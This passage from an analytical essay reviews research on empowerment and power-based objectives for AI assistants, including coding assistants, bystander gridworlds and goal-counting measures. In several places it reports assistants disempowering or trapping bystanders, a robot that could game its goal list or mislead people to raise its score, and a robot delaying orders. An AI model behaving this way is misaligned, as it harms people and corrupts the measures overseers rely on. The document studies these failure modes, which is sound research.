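*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then goes wrong, and the programmer has to fix it. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

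The training needs only finished programs. The researchers cut a program at a random point and ask a language model how likely each possible continuation of the original text is. They keep the longest one for which

$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

and train the assistant to produce it. The threshold η sets how predictable the text has to be. With η = 0.32, the model must give the whole continuation a probability of at least about 80 per cent.

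The link to empowerment is that the information a person's next word carries about the later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about that word. Predictable words therefore have little influence, and the person loses little if the assistant writes them. But an unpredictable word can also be unimportant. A variable's name may be hard to guess and may reappear throughout the program, but the program runs the same whatever the name is.

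In simulations on 554 programming problems, another language model played the human. With one small model as the assistant, the share of problems solved was more than twice as high with Empower as with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, comparing Empower with the same model untrained and limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, and they deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower.

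These measures show what people liked and kept, not whether they solved more problems. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were roughly half as long, so people may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. The study used η = 4, which counts a continuation as predictable even if its probability is as low as about 6 per cent, a much looser standard than in the simulations.

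### Goals that lie outside the count

Empowerment's failure to specify a task matters less when a person supplies one. The other two problems remain, because an assistant can hoard options on someone else's behalf and still ignore what those options contain. In experiments by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, which Cannell cites as an early success, an assistant tried to maximise the number of states another agent could reach. With a long enough planning horizon, it opened doors and stepped aside to let the other agent reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel, but with a shorter horizon it blocked the entrance because the tunnel offered few choices.

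Myers and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. They observe that a couple with a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. The assistant's objective penalizes the couple's goal because reaching it closes off other states. A longer horizon might help if the child opens up enough later possibilities, but the couple may want a child for reasons unrelated to those possibilities.

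The person's goals must also be among the outcomes that the assistant counts and makes available. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' toggle board is an example of what can go wrong when they aren't. A proof can avoid this problem by assuming that goals are uniformly distributed, but this means supposing that people care about every state equally.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant that helps one person affects others nearby. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead. The researchers counted it as *disempowerment* if the bystander had less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random. For comparison, they also trained assistants to infer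 the user's goal and help reach it. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

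The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only when they could move any box. In that case the empowering assistant did less harm, which favours empowerment over inferring goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap in the last row arises because their estimate of the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant already allows for those movements and gains little by freezing the bystander. If this is right, the advantage comes from how they modelled the bystander and might not carry over to other estimates.

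Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally, in 110 new layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across them all, the bystander collected more reward and the user less. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should put first.

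## Putting goals into the measure

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment leaves the choice of goal to them, but it may give them control over things they have no use for. Some researchers accept this objection and conclude that goals have to enter the measure explicitly. The simplest way is to combine empowerment with a reward for a task. A more thorough way is to count the goals a person could attain instead of the states they could reach. Both methods give up the task-independence that Klyubin and colleagues wanted.

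### Empowerment combined with reward

The modified measure that Catenacci Volpi and Polani used in their experiments is *goal-directed empowerment*, the most control an agent can have while still doing well enough at a task. For a horizon of n steps, it is

$$\bar{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s, A^n)] \ge \bar{Q}_s.$$

Here Q(s, aⁿ) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence aⁿ and then acts optimally. The threshold Q̄ₛ is the lowest average the designer will accept in state s.

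Suppose an agent stands at the centre of the five-by-five board, its goal is two cells to the east, and it loses one point per step. If it moves east first, it needs two steps in total. If it stays put first, it needs three, and after any other first move it needs four. With no limit on the average number of steps, the agent can give all five actions equal probability, which yields a score of 2.32 bits and an average of 3.4 steps. If the designer limits the average to 3 steps, the score falls to 2.16 bits, and at 2.5 steps it falls to 1.52. A limit of 2 steps permits only the move east, so the score is zero.

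In practice, Catenacci Volpi and Polani choose a weight μ for the task, and this determines the thresholds. Their version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives higher probability to action sequences that have distinctive results or earn more reward. A weight of zero gives ordinary empowerment.

An agent that only moves towards higher goal-directed empowerment may never reach its goal, because the measure counts good-enough options but doesn't measure which is best. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore gave the agent a separate rule for acting that adds the weighted reward to the information. On their nine-by-nine grid, an agent with a weight of 0.25 reached the goal every time, passing through open areas where it could. A weight of 128 reproduced the ordinary optimal policy. An agent that kept the full 1.93 bits of empowerment earned 1.78 points less on average than one acting optimally.

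The weight determines how much reward the agent will give up to keep control. In the grid with two goals, the path to one goal crossed cells with an extra penalty, and the path to the other crossed slippery cells. With a weight of 10.2, the agent crossed the slippery cells, as an agent that cared only about reward would. With a weight of 6.7, it took the path with the extra penalty to keep control of its movements.

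Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add the two quantities instead of using one to constrain the other. Their agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\alpha R(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \frac{p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

R is the reward, and α and β are the weights. The fraction is the probability of the agent's action given its result, divided by the action's probability before the result is known. The average of its logarithm is the mutual information between action and result. In a second version, the agent first learns empowerment by itself and then receives it as a bonus added to the reward.

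In a grid world with a goal in the lower left, the empowerment term alone gave the highest values to the open area in the upper right, and the reward alone gave the highest values to cells near the goal. Leibfried and colleagues also tested both versions on simulated robots. Empowerment improved early learning on pendulum tasks and on some harder ones, such as controlling a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. But neither version consistently beat soft actor-critic, the strongest of the methods they compared. Leibfried and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the two terms conflict if a task gives high rewards in states with low empowerment.

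An objective that adds a reward to a person's empowerment has a goal, because the reward supplies one. But the empowerment term still counts options whether or not they are useful. An assistant with this objective would score higher for giving the person useless toggles, and only the weights on the two terms would determine whether that gain outweighed the reward.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham remove that indifference by measuring a person's power through *capability*, the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would attain a given goal if they pursued it. A goal g is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen. Its capability in state s is

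$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g, \\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended outside } g, \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average is over what may happen next when the person pursues g, according to the robot's model of how people behave. If γ is 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81. Capability resembles κ, the probability of success in Ringstrom and Schrater's account of tasks, except that κ assumes the best possible policy and capability allows for a person who makes mistakes.

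The person's *individual power*, written W here, combines the capabilities of all the candidate goals:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

If a person can attain k goals with certainty and no others, W is log₂ k. An earlier form of the measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), has the same property.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for W from axioms. Apart from requiring that power rise smoothly with each capability, they are:

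- *Neutrality*: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- *Independence*: a goal with the same capability in two states does not affect which state offers more power.
- *Unreachable goal invariance*: adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
- *Reliability preference*: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
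- *Delay invariance*: multiplying all capabilities by the same discount does not change the order of states.
- *Composition additivity*: if two situations do not interact and the goals are all the combinations of their separate goals, the power in each adds up.

The first three, with the smoothness condition, imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Reliability preference makes each term rise at an increasing rate as capability increases, and delay invariance then restricts the terms to powers of C with an exponent ζ above 1. Additivity requires the logarithm, so someone who can choose any of four rooms and, independently, any of eight radio stations has 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The axioms for capability itself permit more than one form, and Heitzig and Potham describe their choice of the simplest as pragmatic.

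They suggest setting ζ to 2. A person who can attain two of four goals for certain then has 1 bit, while one who has an even chance of attaining each of the four has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. With ζ at 1, both would have 1 bit. This preference for reliability is open to dispute, because a person whose chances at two goals change from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 gains power by this measure but is worse off if they hold the second goal.

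Because of neutrality, individual power is still a count when every capability is 0 or 1, but it counts goals instead of options. Sen's complaint about counting options therefore applies to the list of goals too, and whoever draws up the list has to deal with it.

### What the new measure changes

On the slippery board described earlier, where each action succeeds with probability 0.8, empowerment is 1.2 bits. If there are five candidate goals, each to be in a different one of the five cells after one step, individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(5 × 0.8), or 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that for single choices of this kind, individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment if every outcome is a goal and the person is perfectly rational. Individual power can be smaller than empowerment when the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but leave empowerment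 unchanged.

Mistakes also limit how many choices a robot should offer. Suppose ζ is 2 and a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want from a menu as any one of the others. Individual power peaks at 2.40 bits with 19 items and falls to 1.50 bits with 100. Empowerment keeps rising, to 6.64 bits with 100 items, so a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many items as possible.

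The measure also reduces hoarding on a person's behalf, though not entirely. Once a robot carries out an irreversible order, the person can no longer change their mind, so a robot that protects their power has a reason to delay. But Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. In one of their examples, a person makes a mistake one time in ten, and the robot decides how many confirmations to require. With γ at 0.99, acting on the first order gives a capability of 0.89, while requiring one confirmation raises it to 0.96. Requiring a second would lower it slightly, because the added delay would outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes.

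To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that favours those with least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}.$$

W_h is the power of person h, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. If four people have one bit of power each and ξ is 2, no gain to three of them would make up for the fourth losing that bit. An equally weighted sum, such as the one Yang and colleagues tested, would allow the loss if the other three gained enough.

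### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect capability to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the amount that an observer who watches what happens can learn, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing. Writing G for the goal, A for the person's actions and ξ for the path of states, they prove that

$$B(s) \le I(G; \xi) \le I(A \to \xi) \le E(s).$$

B is a floor that rises with individual power, I(G; ξ) is goal revelation, and E is empowerment in its closed-loop form, with the whole path as output. The remaining quantity, *directed information*, adds up how much the person's actions so far reveal about each next state, beyond what the earlier states already reveal. It excludes correlations that arise only because the person reacts to events. If someone calls out the result of each coin toss, their words match the tosses perfectly, but the directed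 information from words to tosses is zero.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no path satisfies more than one of them. If people usually attain their goals, an observer who guesses that a person wanted whatever they attained is usually right, so the path must carry information about the goal. The guess is wrong with probability at most e = 1 − 2ᵂ/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain a good guesser can remain, then gives

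$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2(N-1),$$

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the bound on errors is no better than random guessing, B is zero.

Revelation cannot exceed directed information, because the goal affects the world only through what the person does. Directed information cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum of directed information over all possible ways of acting, including the way the person actually acts.

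None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Empowerment can be high when the person's actual behaviour has no effect, as on the toggle board, where people who pursue their goals only try doors that will not open. Directed information can be high without revelation if the person wanders at random regardless of their goal, since the path then depends on their actions but not on the goal. The gap between directed information and revelation disappears when people pursue each goal by a fixed rule.

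People's actions can also fail to fully reveal their goals because different goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours produce results that look alike. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal, however skilfully people act.

### A scrambled interface

High revelation does not imply that people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an interface that serves two equally likely goals. It delivers the result the person wants with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. An observer learns the goal nine times in ten and learns nothing about it the rest of the time, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

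Now suppose someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces the other's result. An observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal just as well as before, but the person never attains it.

| | Working interface | Scrambled interface |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 90% | 0% |
| Floor from individual power | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

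An assistant that maximised revelation would therefore have no reason to prefer the working interface. Relabelling the goals in this way never changes revelation, however many goals there are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point to a similar result in earlier work on assistive interfaces, where randomly reassigning the keys did not change how much information the commands carried about the results.

The example assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and again succeed nine times in ten. A defender of empowerment could say that channel capacity measures what people can do once they have learned the controls, and that the swap does not change this. This reply works for two buttons but is less convincing for an interface that people cannot easily relearn.

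Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. It applies even when goals overlap. Let P be the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursue, and K the average number of candidate goals that an interaction satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. Then

$$I(G;\xi) \ge P \log_2 \frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P) \log_2 \frac{1-P}{1-K/N}.$$

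The right side measures how far the success rate P is from K/N, the rate expected by chance. For the working interface, P is 0.9 and K/N is 0.45, which gives a floor of 0.65 bits. For the scrambled interface, P is 0 and the floor rises to 0.86 bits, because failing every time is even further from chance by this measure. Using the floor to monitor a system therefore requires checking that P is above K/N. It also requires records of which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this figure, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

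### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated random environments, with 50,000 states in all, that show how large the gaps are without relying on an example built to produce them. Each state offered eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Any outcome could be the simulated person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

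The chain of inequalities held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent, was goal revelation. The floor averaged 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the empowerment, so the bottom of the chain must be the floor computed from individual power rather than individual power itself. Identifying one of five goals takes 2.32 bits, so most of the information about the goal remained hidden. Noise in the outcomes accounted for 1.687 bits of the missing information, and goals that led to the same action for 0.138.

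The same state out of 50 scored highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since choosing at random would produce a match only 2 per cent of the time. The misses were also small, with the state highest in revelation ranking, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement weakened as the number of goals and actions grew.

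Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' caution that the setup favours agreement applies here too, because everything in it is worth controlling and no connections are scrambled. Adding things that are worthless to control, or scrambling connections, can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation therefore supports using empowerment as a rough substitute where people might want any of the outcomes, but it does not estimate how often real environments are like that.

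### Who chooses the goals

To measure power by goals, someone has to choose the set of candidate goals, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, but this does not settle how finely to divide the states. If every final state of the toggle board counted as a separate goal, each policy would get the same score as it does under empowerment, so the toggle policy would again score higher. The capability measure favours the assistance policy only if the list of goals includes the rooms and either leaves out the patterns or groups most of them together.

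Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from the representations of common human goals inside large language models. This would use statistical information about what people in general want, without data on any particular person. The robot would not need to know which goal a person holds, but it would need a model of how people act when they pursue each one, and errors in that model would carry over to the score.

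A robot that maximises the measure may also have an incentive to influence the list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that it "can game that choice". Suppose a person can attain four goals for certain, which gives 2 bits. If the robot could split each goal into sixteen variants that make no difference to the person, the score would still rise to 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham are also concerned about "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world, and they call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail. They acknowledge that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped them attain more goals.

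The robot could depend less on a fixed list of goals if it learned which ones a person holds. It could start with no assumption about them and give more weight to the likelier goals as it observes the person, so the sum over goals would become a weighted average. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could adjust how fast the robot learns and forgets to get any behavior between that of an agent that only preserves a person's power and that of an assistant that pursues the person's actual goal.

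## Whether the hierarchy answers the objection or moves it

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power requires someone to draw up a list of goals. Ringstrom's reply is meant to avoid this step, because his agent works out its goals and their value from its own model of the world. The reply answers the charge of silence well and the charge of hoarding partly. It answers the charge of indifference to content only if the model already leaves out whatever doesn't matter.

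### A plan with named steps

The selection formula in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* returns a sequence of sub-policies, each with a recognisable goal, such as fetching the key or drinking at the lake. It therefore gives the traveller with the rail pass an itinerary as well as a score. Ties remain, as between the berries and the two rooms, but any rule that maximises something can produce ties.

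An agent can also use empowerment to form a plan without a hierarchy. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent in a world of blocks that measures empowerment over sequences of fifteen actions but compares only states one step away. It picks up a block because holding one gives it more options, and later places the block over a stream of lava for the same reason. An onlooker might think it wanted to reach the other side, though nobody gave it that goal. Ringstrom's agent looks further ahead and plans in terms of events rather than single moves, which makes its plans easier to check. But even a simple empowerment maximiser has something to do until it reaches a peak, and the harder question is what it does after that.

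### Needs that run down

A greedy empowerment maximiser tends to stop when it reaches a peak in empowerment, as the agent does at the centre of the five-by-five board. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent balancing a pole keeps adjusting its actions, but only because the upright position is unstable. Its paths are highly predictable, and a more precise estimate of empowerment makes them vary even less. In the block world, the bridge brings a large gain, while most later structures, such as staircases and holes, bring smaller ones.

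In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Anatoly Belikov proposes a need similar to the thirst that keeps Ringstrom and Schrater's badger moving. He gives the agent an energy level between 0 and 1, which every action lowers. Below a critical level, the agent's movements become noisy or some of its actions stop working, so its empowerment falls until it recharges. He expects the agent to cycle through foraging, playing and returning to base, but he presents this as an experiment still to be done.

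Such needs do keep producing tasks, but the tasks are upkeep, and an agent can do them and nothing else. In the earlier example of the badger at the lake, a drink doesn't raise the badger's empowerment until its hydration falls to level 8, when the longest of the four trips would kill it. A drink then raises its empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. If every trip would leave the badger with fewer outcomes than it has at the lake, it does best by staying there and drinking every third step, whereas without thirst it would stand still.

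The loop is larger when different needs require different places. In one of Ringstrom and Schrater's examples, an agent would overheat on the direct route to its goal, so it goes to a cold region first. An agent with water in one region and shade in another could never settle in either. It would also find new gains if its model kept acquiring new state spaces, but its tasks would then depend on which ones.

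*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* proposes a different way to keep agents from stalling. Its agents maximise the variety of the paths they will take, rather than the variety of those they could take. Such an agent uses its options, but the objective gives it no reason to prefer one varied path that keeps it alive over another.

### Renaming, merging and splitting outcomes

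Two facts about mutual information determine how the content of an outcome can affect the score. As Jung and colleagues note, the transition probabilities fully specify empowerment. Suppose a function f gives each outcome a new name, with no two outcomes sharing one. Then

$$I(A; f(S')) = I(A; S').$$

Both entropies in the definition are sums over probabilities, and renaming the outcomes doesn't change those probabilities. If neither agent looks beyond its next action, an agent that can enter any of eight hospital wards therefore has the same 3 bits of empowerment as one that can flip any of eight useless switches.

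Merging outcomes is different. Let T be a coarser description of the result that treats some different outcomes as the same. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A; S') = I(A; T) + I(A; S' \mid T) \ge I(A; T).$$

The term I(A; S′ | T) is the information the actions give about the details that T leaves out, and it cannot be negative. This holds for every distribution over actions, including the one that is best for T, so merging outcomes can never raise the capacity and splitting them can never lower it. Splitting can raise it if the agent controls the new distinction. For example, if the agent can reach each of four outcomes with certainty, merging two of them lowers the capacity from 2 bits to 1.58. Recording a coin toss as well doubles the number of possible outcomes but leaves the capacity unchanged, because the agent cannot influence the coin.

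Recording the whole path instead of only its end is an example of splitting. Belikov shows that this never lowers the score, because the intermediate states make the actions easier to recover.

A state can also include the agent's memory. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. After the first choice it always sees 0. After the second it sees 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. If the first choice was random and the agent has forgotten it, neither choice alone carries any information about what it sees next, but together they carry one bit, which an agent that remembers its first choice can use.

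With continuous quantities, the designer has to settle how fine the distinctions are before the score means anything. Belikov considers a result equal to the agent's action plus random noise. If the actions have a typical spread σ and the noise a typical spread N, and both follow normal distributions, the standard formula gives

$$I(A; S') = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N^2}\right).$$

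When σ is ten times N, this is 3.33 bits. Reducing the noise to a tenth raises it to 6.64 bits, and with no noise it is infinite. Belikov suggests keeping the value finite by limiting the range of actions and adding noise. Whoever chooses how much noise to add is then deciding which differences count.

The consequences of an outcome affect its score. The key scores higher than the berries because it opens a door, and renaming the key would not change that. But the agent values the door by counting the outcomes behind it, and that count again depends on the state encoding. For a given world, set of actions and horizon, the content of an outcome therefore affects the score only through the state encoding.

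### A room of useless switches

Adding a room to the constructed example with the key, the berries and the pit shows how the encoding can determine the agent's task. The room has a panel of eight switches that control nothing. It closes permanently if the agent does anything else first, and it closes behind the agent if the agent goes in. Inside, the agent can flip any one of the switches, so it has eight possible outcomes. As before, the agent can complete each sub-policy only once, and both horizons are one sub-policy long.

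The agent can now reach four outcomes from the start, which is 2 bits of empowerment. It can reach four after fetching the key, two after eating the berries, one after entering the pit and eight after entering the switch room. The gains are 0, −1, −2 and +1 bits, so the agent chooses the switch room.

The room and its switches no longer produce goals if the designer leaves them out of the high-level spaces. The agent then has its original three outcomes and chooses the key again. The table adds two more encodings of the same world. In one, the agent records only whether any switch has moved. In the other, it records each switch and which of five corners it visits in each of the two rooms behind the locked door.

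| What the agent records | Key | Berries | Pit | Switch room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch | 0 | −1 | −2 | +1 | Switch room |
| Nothing about the switch room | +0.42 | −0.58 | −1.58 | Not a goal | Key |
| Whether any switch has moved | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | Key |
| Each switch, and ten corners | +1.58 | −1 | −2 | +1 | Key |

In the last row, the key leaves twelve outcomes: the berries, the pit and ten corners. The agent prefers the key again, although nothing behind the door has changed.

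The closing room simplifies the arithmetic but does not cause the result. If the room stayed open, the gain would be 0.32 bits for the key and more than 1 bit for the switches. Looking further ahead does not help either. Over three sub-policies, the agent could leave 56 different combinations of three flipped switches, but only ten final states by way of the key, if arrival times don't count. Once in the switch room, the agent would not use the switches if it could stand still, because flipping one would leave seven, a loss of 0.19 bits.

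Less artificial systems can have the same problem. Belikov describes a robot that can write in a notebook and might learn to fill it with random symbols. In another example, two agents take turns sending messages and reply predictably. With an alphabet of 26 messages, each can earn log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, from an exchange that accomplishes nothing. He thinks an agent's fascination with a switch that has many settings is "likely not solvable on agent's side", and looks for a remedy in the environment. Hunger could drive the agent away from the switch, but once it had eaten, it would have the same reason to return. Other agents could disturb it, but they might also settle into each keeping its own toy.

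Ringstrom is open about putting objectives into state spaces. He contrasts his agent, which has a separate state space for each objective, with agents in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which have a separate value function for each. Where another designer might reward the agent for earning money, he would add a space that records its wealth. The advantages are that the space can have a ceiling, such as the 999 coins a character can carry in some video games, and that the agent can later spend the money on other tasks.

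But the number of levels in the space also acts as a weight. An agent that could reliably finish with any amount from 0 to 999 coins would get 9.97 bits from its wealth. If the designer recorded wealth only in hundreds, the agent would get 3.32 bits, the same as from full control over ten levels of hydration. The choice of rounding would therefore change how much wealth counts relative to hydration.

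### The argument from embodiment

Defenders' best answer is that an agent's spaces are not arbitrary. A badger does not choose to have a level of hydration, because it has a body that dries out. Its senses register some differences and not others, and it learned its abstractions by living in a particular place. Salge and colleagues had already said that an agent's embodiment determines its empowerment. Ringstrom and Schrater go further and define an agent as a system that can interpret a thing's significance "relative to its own structure" and act on it as a reason. They also regard their way of dividing up the world as critical for "carving nature at its joints".

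One can divide the world wrongly. Ringstrom and Schrater's separate predictions for place and thirst work only if a trip affects thirst through its length alone. If walking uphill made the badger thirstier, the model's predictions would be wrong. The discovery of "lap cells" in animals, which Ringstrom and Schrater cite, further supports the argument. These cells record how many times an animal has gone round a loop of corridors to get food. The animal has apparently learned an abstract space much like the ones in their model.

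However, the useless switches also satisfy the demand for accurate divisions about as well as anything could, because each switch changes independently of everything else. An agent trying to predict the whole world has a reason to record all eight. An agent with limited memory could leave them out, but to decide what to leave out, it must know which predictions it needs. The lap cells fit this explanation, because the laps mattered to the animal as a way to get food.

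Christov-Moore, Juliani, Polani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, use mortality to supply the missing standard. They describe an embodied agent as part of its environment, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and the processes by which it chooses. Unless it acts, it drifts towards a terminal state it cannot leave, so it needs a drive to stay within safe limits. They propose empowerment as a way to sustain this drive over long periods, because an agent with many options has more ways to avoid danger. The agent should be especially careful about actions that are hard to undo, such as smashing a glass jar rather than taking off its lid.

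This argument gives the agent a reason to ignore options that do not help it survive. If the switch room contains no food, a hungry agent that looks far enough ahead will foresee dying there and stay away. But if someone puts food and water in the room, the agent can live there indefinitely with all eight switches. Mortality rules out the options that kill the agent, but it does not rank the options that remain.

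A defender could also use survival for the ranking. Christov-Moore and colleagues come close to this when they base valence on changes in the agent's predicted ability to avoid terminal states, whereas Ringstrom and Schrater use the term to mean a gain in empowerment. If survival were the standard, the switches would be worthless even in a room full of food. But the agent would then have the goal of staying alive, and empowerment would only be an estimate of how well it was meeting that goal. Everything else people care about would matter only if it helped them survive.

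Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe experiments in which the encoding seems to determine what the agent cares about. In one study, agents that could observe a partner's bodily needs began to help only when the researchers made those needs part of the agents' own drive. In another, which used the objective that rewards varied paths, an agent whose representation included a pet's states gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move about more. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat these results as support for the idea that care arises when the boundaries of the self expand, but the results are also evidence that someone had to draw those boundaries.

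### Agents that shape their own representations

If the problem is that a designer imposes the encoding, the agent could develop its own. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent-centric learning* that an agent maximising its control over states someone else has defined may become specialised only in the quirks of that definition. They propose *representational empowerment*, which measures the agent's control over its own knowledge. In the video game *Minecraft*, an ordinary empowerment maximiser might build a fortress suited to a forest, which would be no use in a desert. An agent maximising representational empowerment would instead acquire knowledge of materials and building techniques.

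The agent keeps a library Z of representations, such as short programs, and has a set of operations for modifying them. Its score is

$$\text{RepEmp}(Z) = \max I(Z'; \omega \mid Z),$$

where ω is a sequence of operations, Z′ is the library that results, and the maximum is over ways of choosing the sequence. This is the same channel capacity as before, with changes to the agent's knowledge in place of its actions and a new library in place of the later state. A high score means that the agent can turn its library into many different ones predictably.

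Zhou and colleagues illustrate the measure with programs for writing melodies. One library contains "up" and "down", which raise and lower the pitch. A second contains "move", which can do either, and "repeat". Each program has three variants, so each library has nine combinations that differ in their text. They estimate that only about six of the first library's combinations really differ, because rising and falling patterns overlap, which gives 2.59 bits. They credit the second with eighteen, or 4.17 bits, because "move" can also form more complex patterns. A third library, with a neural network that can generate almost any melody, offers more variety, at 4.39 bits, but loses 0.75 bits because many changes to the network have unpredictable effects.

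The second library scores highest, as intuition suggests. But if we counted different texts, the first two would tie at log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The difference between them comes entirely from a judgement about which programs do the same thing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how one measures the distance between representations and on which operations the designer provides. They suggest comparing programs by their behaviour when run, and perhaps learning a measure of similarity relevant to the agent's tasks.

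Tasks also come in earlier, because the agent considers a new program for its library only after the program has proved useful in a task. In the melody example, the agent receives a reward for matching a target tune. Requiring this proof is a sensible way to keep useless programs out of the library, but it also means that the agent does not develop its encoding from empowerment alone.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

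The argument from embodiment explains a good deal about living things. A badger's encoding, for example, is a fact about the badger that researchers would have to discover. If they knew which states its brain distinguishes and how its body changes, they could calculate which plans would increase its empowerment and compare those plans with what it does.

A measure can explain what an animal pursues without showing that the animal should pursue it. Belikov considers empowerment well suited to modelling why some people become hooked on computer games, which offer many states and immediate, predictable control. If he is right, empowerment explains the habit, but that is not a reason to keep playing. A defender can answer that a longer horizon would count the friendships and jobs that the player loses. This answer works when the habit takes away other options, but it doesn't explain why a player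 who could stop at any time ought to be doing something better.

Ringstrom and Schrater might deny that there is a further question. They argue that agents construct their preferences from their situation and history. If all reasons depend on an agent's structure, nothing outside the badger could determine what it should do. That position about value is defensible, but the mathematics of empowerment does not establish it, and someone could hold it equally about an agent whose structure included a reward function. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe evolution as a pressure to design good reward functions, ones that lead to evolutionary success across environments. Evolution can therefore explain a creature's rewards as well as its state spaces, so an evolutionary origin does not favour either as the source of its goals.

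For a designed system, the argument is weaker still. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that experimenters often designate terminal states arbitrarily, and that these may only end one round of a simulation and start the next. They list ways to make a simulated body vulnerable, such as a counter for accumulated damage or a store of energy that limits the precision of its senses. A designer decides which of these to include and how quickly each runs down. A real robot's battery does go flat, so its hardware determines some of its encoding, but not whether its model should record each switch on a wall.

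### Where each approach puts the value judgement

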